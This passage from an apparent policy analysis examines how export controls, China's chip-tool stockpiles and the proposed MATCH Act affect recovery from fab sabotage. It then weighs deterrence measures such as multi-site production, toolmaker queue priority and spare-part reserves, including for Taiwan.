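All the recovery times assume that the owner can buy new machines. A chipmaker in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States can, if it waits long enough. China can't buy EUV scanners, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019. China has therefore made its most advanced chips with immersion DUV scanners, which export controls have since targeted too.

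China has prepared for this by buying early. NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* cites a congressional report that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, or 39% of the main toolmakers' revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says that Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are probably running in Chinese fabs. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough equipment for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

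Machines stockpiled for growth can also replace losses. If a company planned to expand by 20% of its present capacity each year (an invented figure), machines for three years of growth could replace 60% of that capacity, but none would be left for expansion. The company would also need people who could install and maintain the machines. IO+ reports that without ASML's servicing, yields in Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

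The *MATCH Act*, a bill before the US Congress, covers both sales and servicing of chipmaking tools. American toolmakers already can't service advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The bill would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the American rules. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version allows 150 days for diplomacy, extendable by up to 90. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign companies' machines directly. It would also require licences for repairs and software updates at the listed Chinese plants, and would normally refuse them.

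Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version. In committee, an amendment dropped a ban on selling China a type of etching tool, which left immersion DUV scanners as the only equipment that nobody could export to any buyer in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence act, and *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's version of that act would include it. Congress hadn't passed the bill by 25 November, when a spokeswoman for one of its sponsors said she still expected it to be attached to the act. The same day, the Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing that his government was working to make sure the bill never passed.

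Supporters and critics disagree about how much a servicing ban would achieve. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says a ban could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Critics told IO+ that Chinese engineers might take the machines apart and copy them, and Dassen has argued that the restrictions would speed up China's own toolmakers. Both sides could be right, since a ban could cut output for several years and still leave China less dependent on foreign tools afterwards. Tom's Hardware notes that China has no domestic immersion scanner confirmed in production use.

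Some of the cost would fall on the Netherlands. Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14% to 15%, or almost €5 billion at 2025 sales. That is well above the usual estimates of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for ASML's service revenue from China, so his figure probably includes lost machine sales.

These export controls make conquest less rewarding, since an occupier couldn't service or replace the machines it captured. They also make China more vulnerable to the loss of its own fabs, because its recovery time would depend on how soon it could build scanners itself. If China and a country with access to ASML each lost a fab, the country with access would need two to four years to recover, while China might need ten.

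But the controls also weaken the Broken Nest threat, because China has less to lose from the destruction of a 3 nm fab if it can't buy most of what the fab makes. China still gets some advanced chips, since Washington has let Nvidia sell to it in return for a quarter of the proceeds, and it buys older chips from Taiwan. But a Chinese leader might care less about TSMC's newest fabs today than in 2021, and might see their loss as a way for China to catch up.

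The imbalance is a problem for MAIM too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a standoff based on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. If one side could replace its losses and the other couldn't, the weaker side would have more reason to hide its projects and stockpile equipment, which would make it harder to watch.

### Measures that strengthen denial

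A fast recovery would weaken the motive for sabotage, but even if everything went well, the reference fab would need nine months to make its first good wafers. A saboteur who wanted a delay of only six months would get it. An owner can do more to deter sabotage by making sure that one attack removes only a small part of its output.

The best way to do that is to qualify the same process at several sites. If two fabs, each half the reference size, shared the work, replacing one of them would still take about 26 months, because the ramp takes a year no matter how few scanners the fab needs. But the loss would be one million wafers instead of two million, and an attacker would have to destroy both fabs to stop all production. The surviving fab could also supply reference wafers, trained staff and some of the masks, and customers could move their orders to it without redesigning their chips.

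Making chips at several sites costs more than making them at one, but chipmakers don't publish the difference for a single process. The value of the protection is easier to estimate. At $20,000 a wafer, a million wafers saved is $20 billion in sales. Assuming a 1% chance of losing the fab each year, the owner should be willing to pay up to $200 million a year for a second site, before counting its customers' losses. That alone wouldn't pay for a second leading-edge fab, but it could justify splitting a planned expansion between two places.

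An agreed place in the queue should be much cheaper than the second site. For the reference fab, priority for the ordinary tools would save about as many wafers as the second site, and getting a quarter of ASML's output instead of a tenth would save almost as many. Doing both would save less than the sum of the two, because each shortens a different part of the same wait. Chipmakers could write such terms into contracts now, while ASML is still holding back orders for 2029 and 2030. Government powers over priority orders are too uncertain to rely on. A reserve of spare scanners would cost about $900 million a year, several times what queue priority would be worth to the owner.

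Stocks of spare parts help if many of the tools can be repaired. ASML has been opening repair, training and refurbishment centres in Taiwan and South Korea, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Its largest refurbishment centre, which overhauls machines from its oldest surviving product line, is in Taoyuan, Taiwan. Centres close to customers shorten ordinary repairs, but an attack or blockade could cut them off along with the fabs. A second stock of parts in another country would be much safer, though the parts would take a little longer to arrive.

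These measures can deter an attacker only if it knows about them beforehand. A fab's owner could announce that a second site had qualified its process, or that toolmakers had agreed to serve it first, without revealing where it kept its spare parts. A deal made after the attack would shorten the recovery but wouldn't have deterred the attack.

Researchers at RAND recommend something similar for AI as a whole. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure, and to exchange promises with China not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Neither approach depends on anyone believing a threat. But dispersal would take years, and until then, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, AI development is vulnerable to sabotage whether or not anyone approves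 of it.

For Taiwan, the two kinds of denial can conflict. Spare parts, trained engineers and complete records on the island would help TSMC recover from sabotage, but they would also help an occupier restart the fabs. Keeping the second set of parts and records abroad, and planning where the engineers would go, would serve both purposes, as would a second site outside Taiwan.
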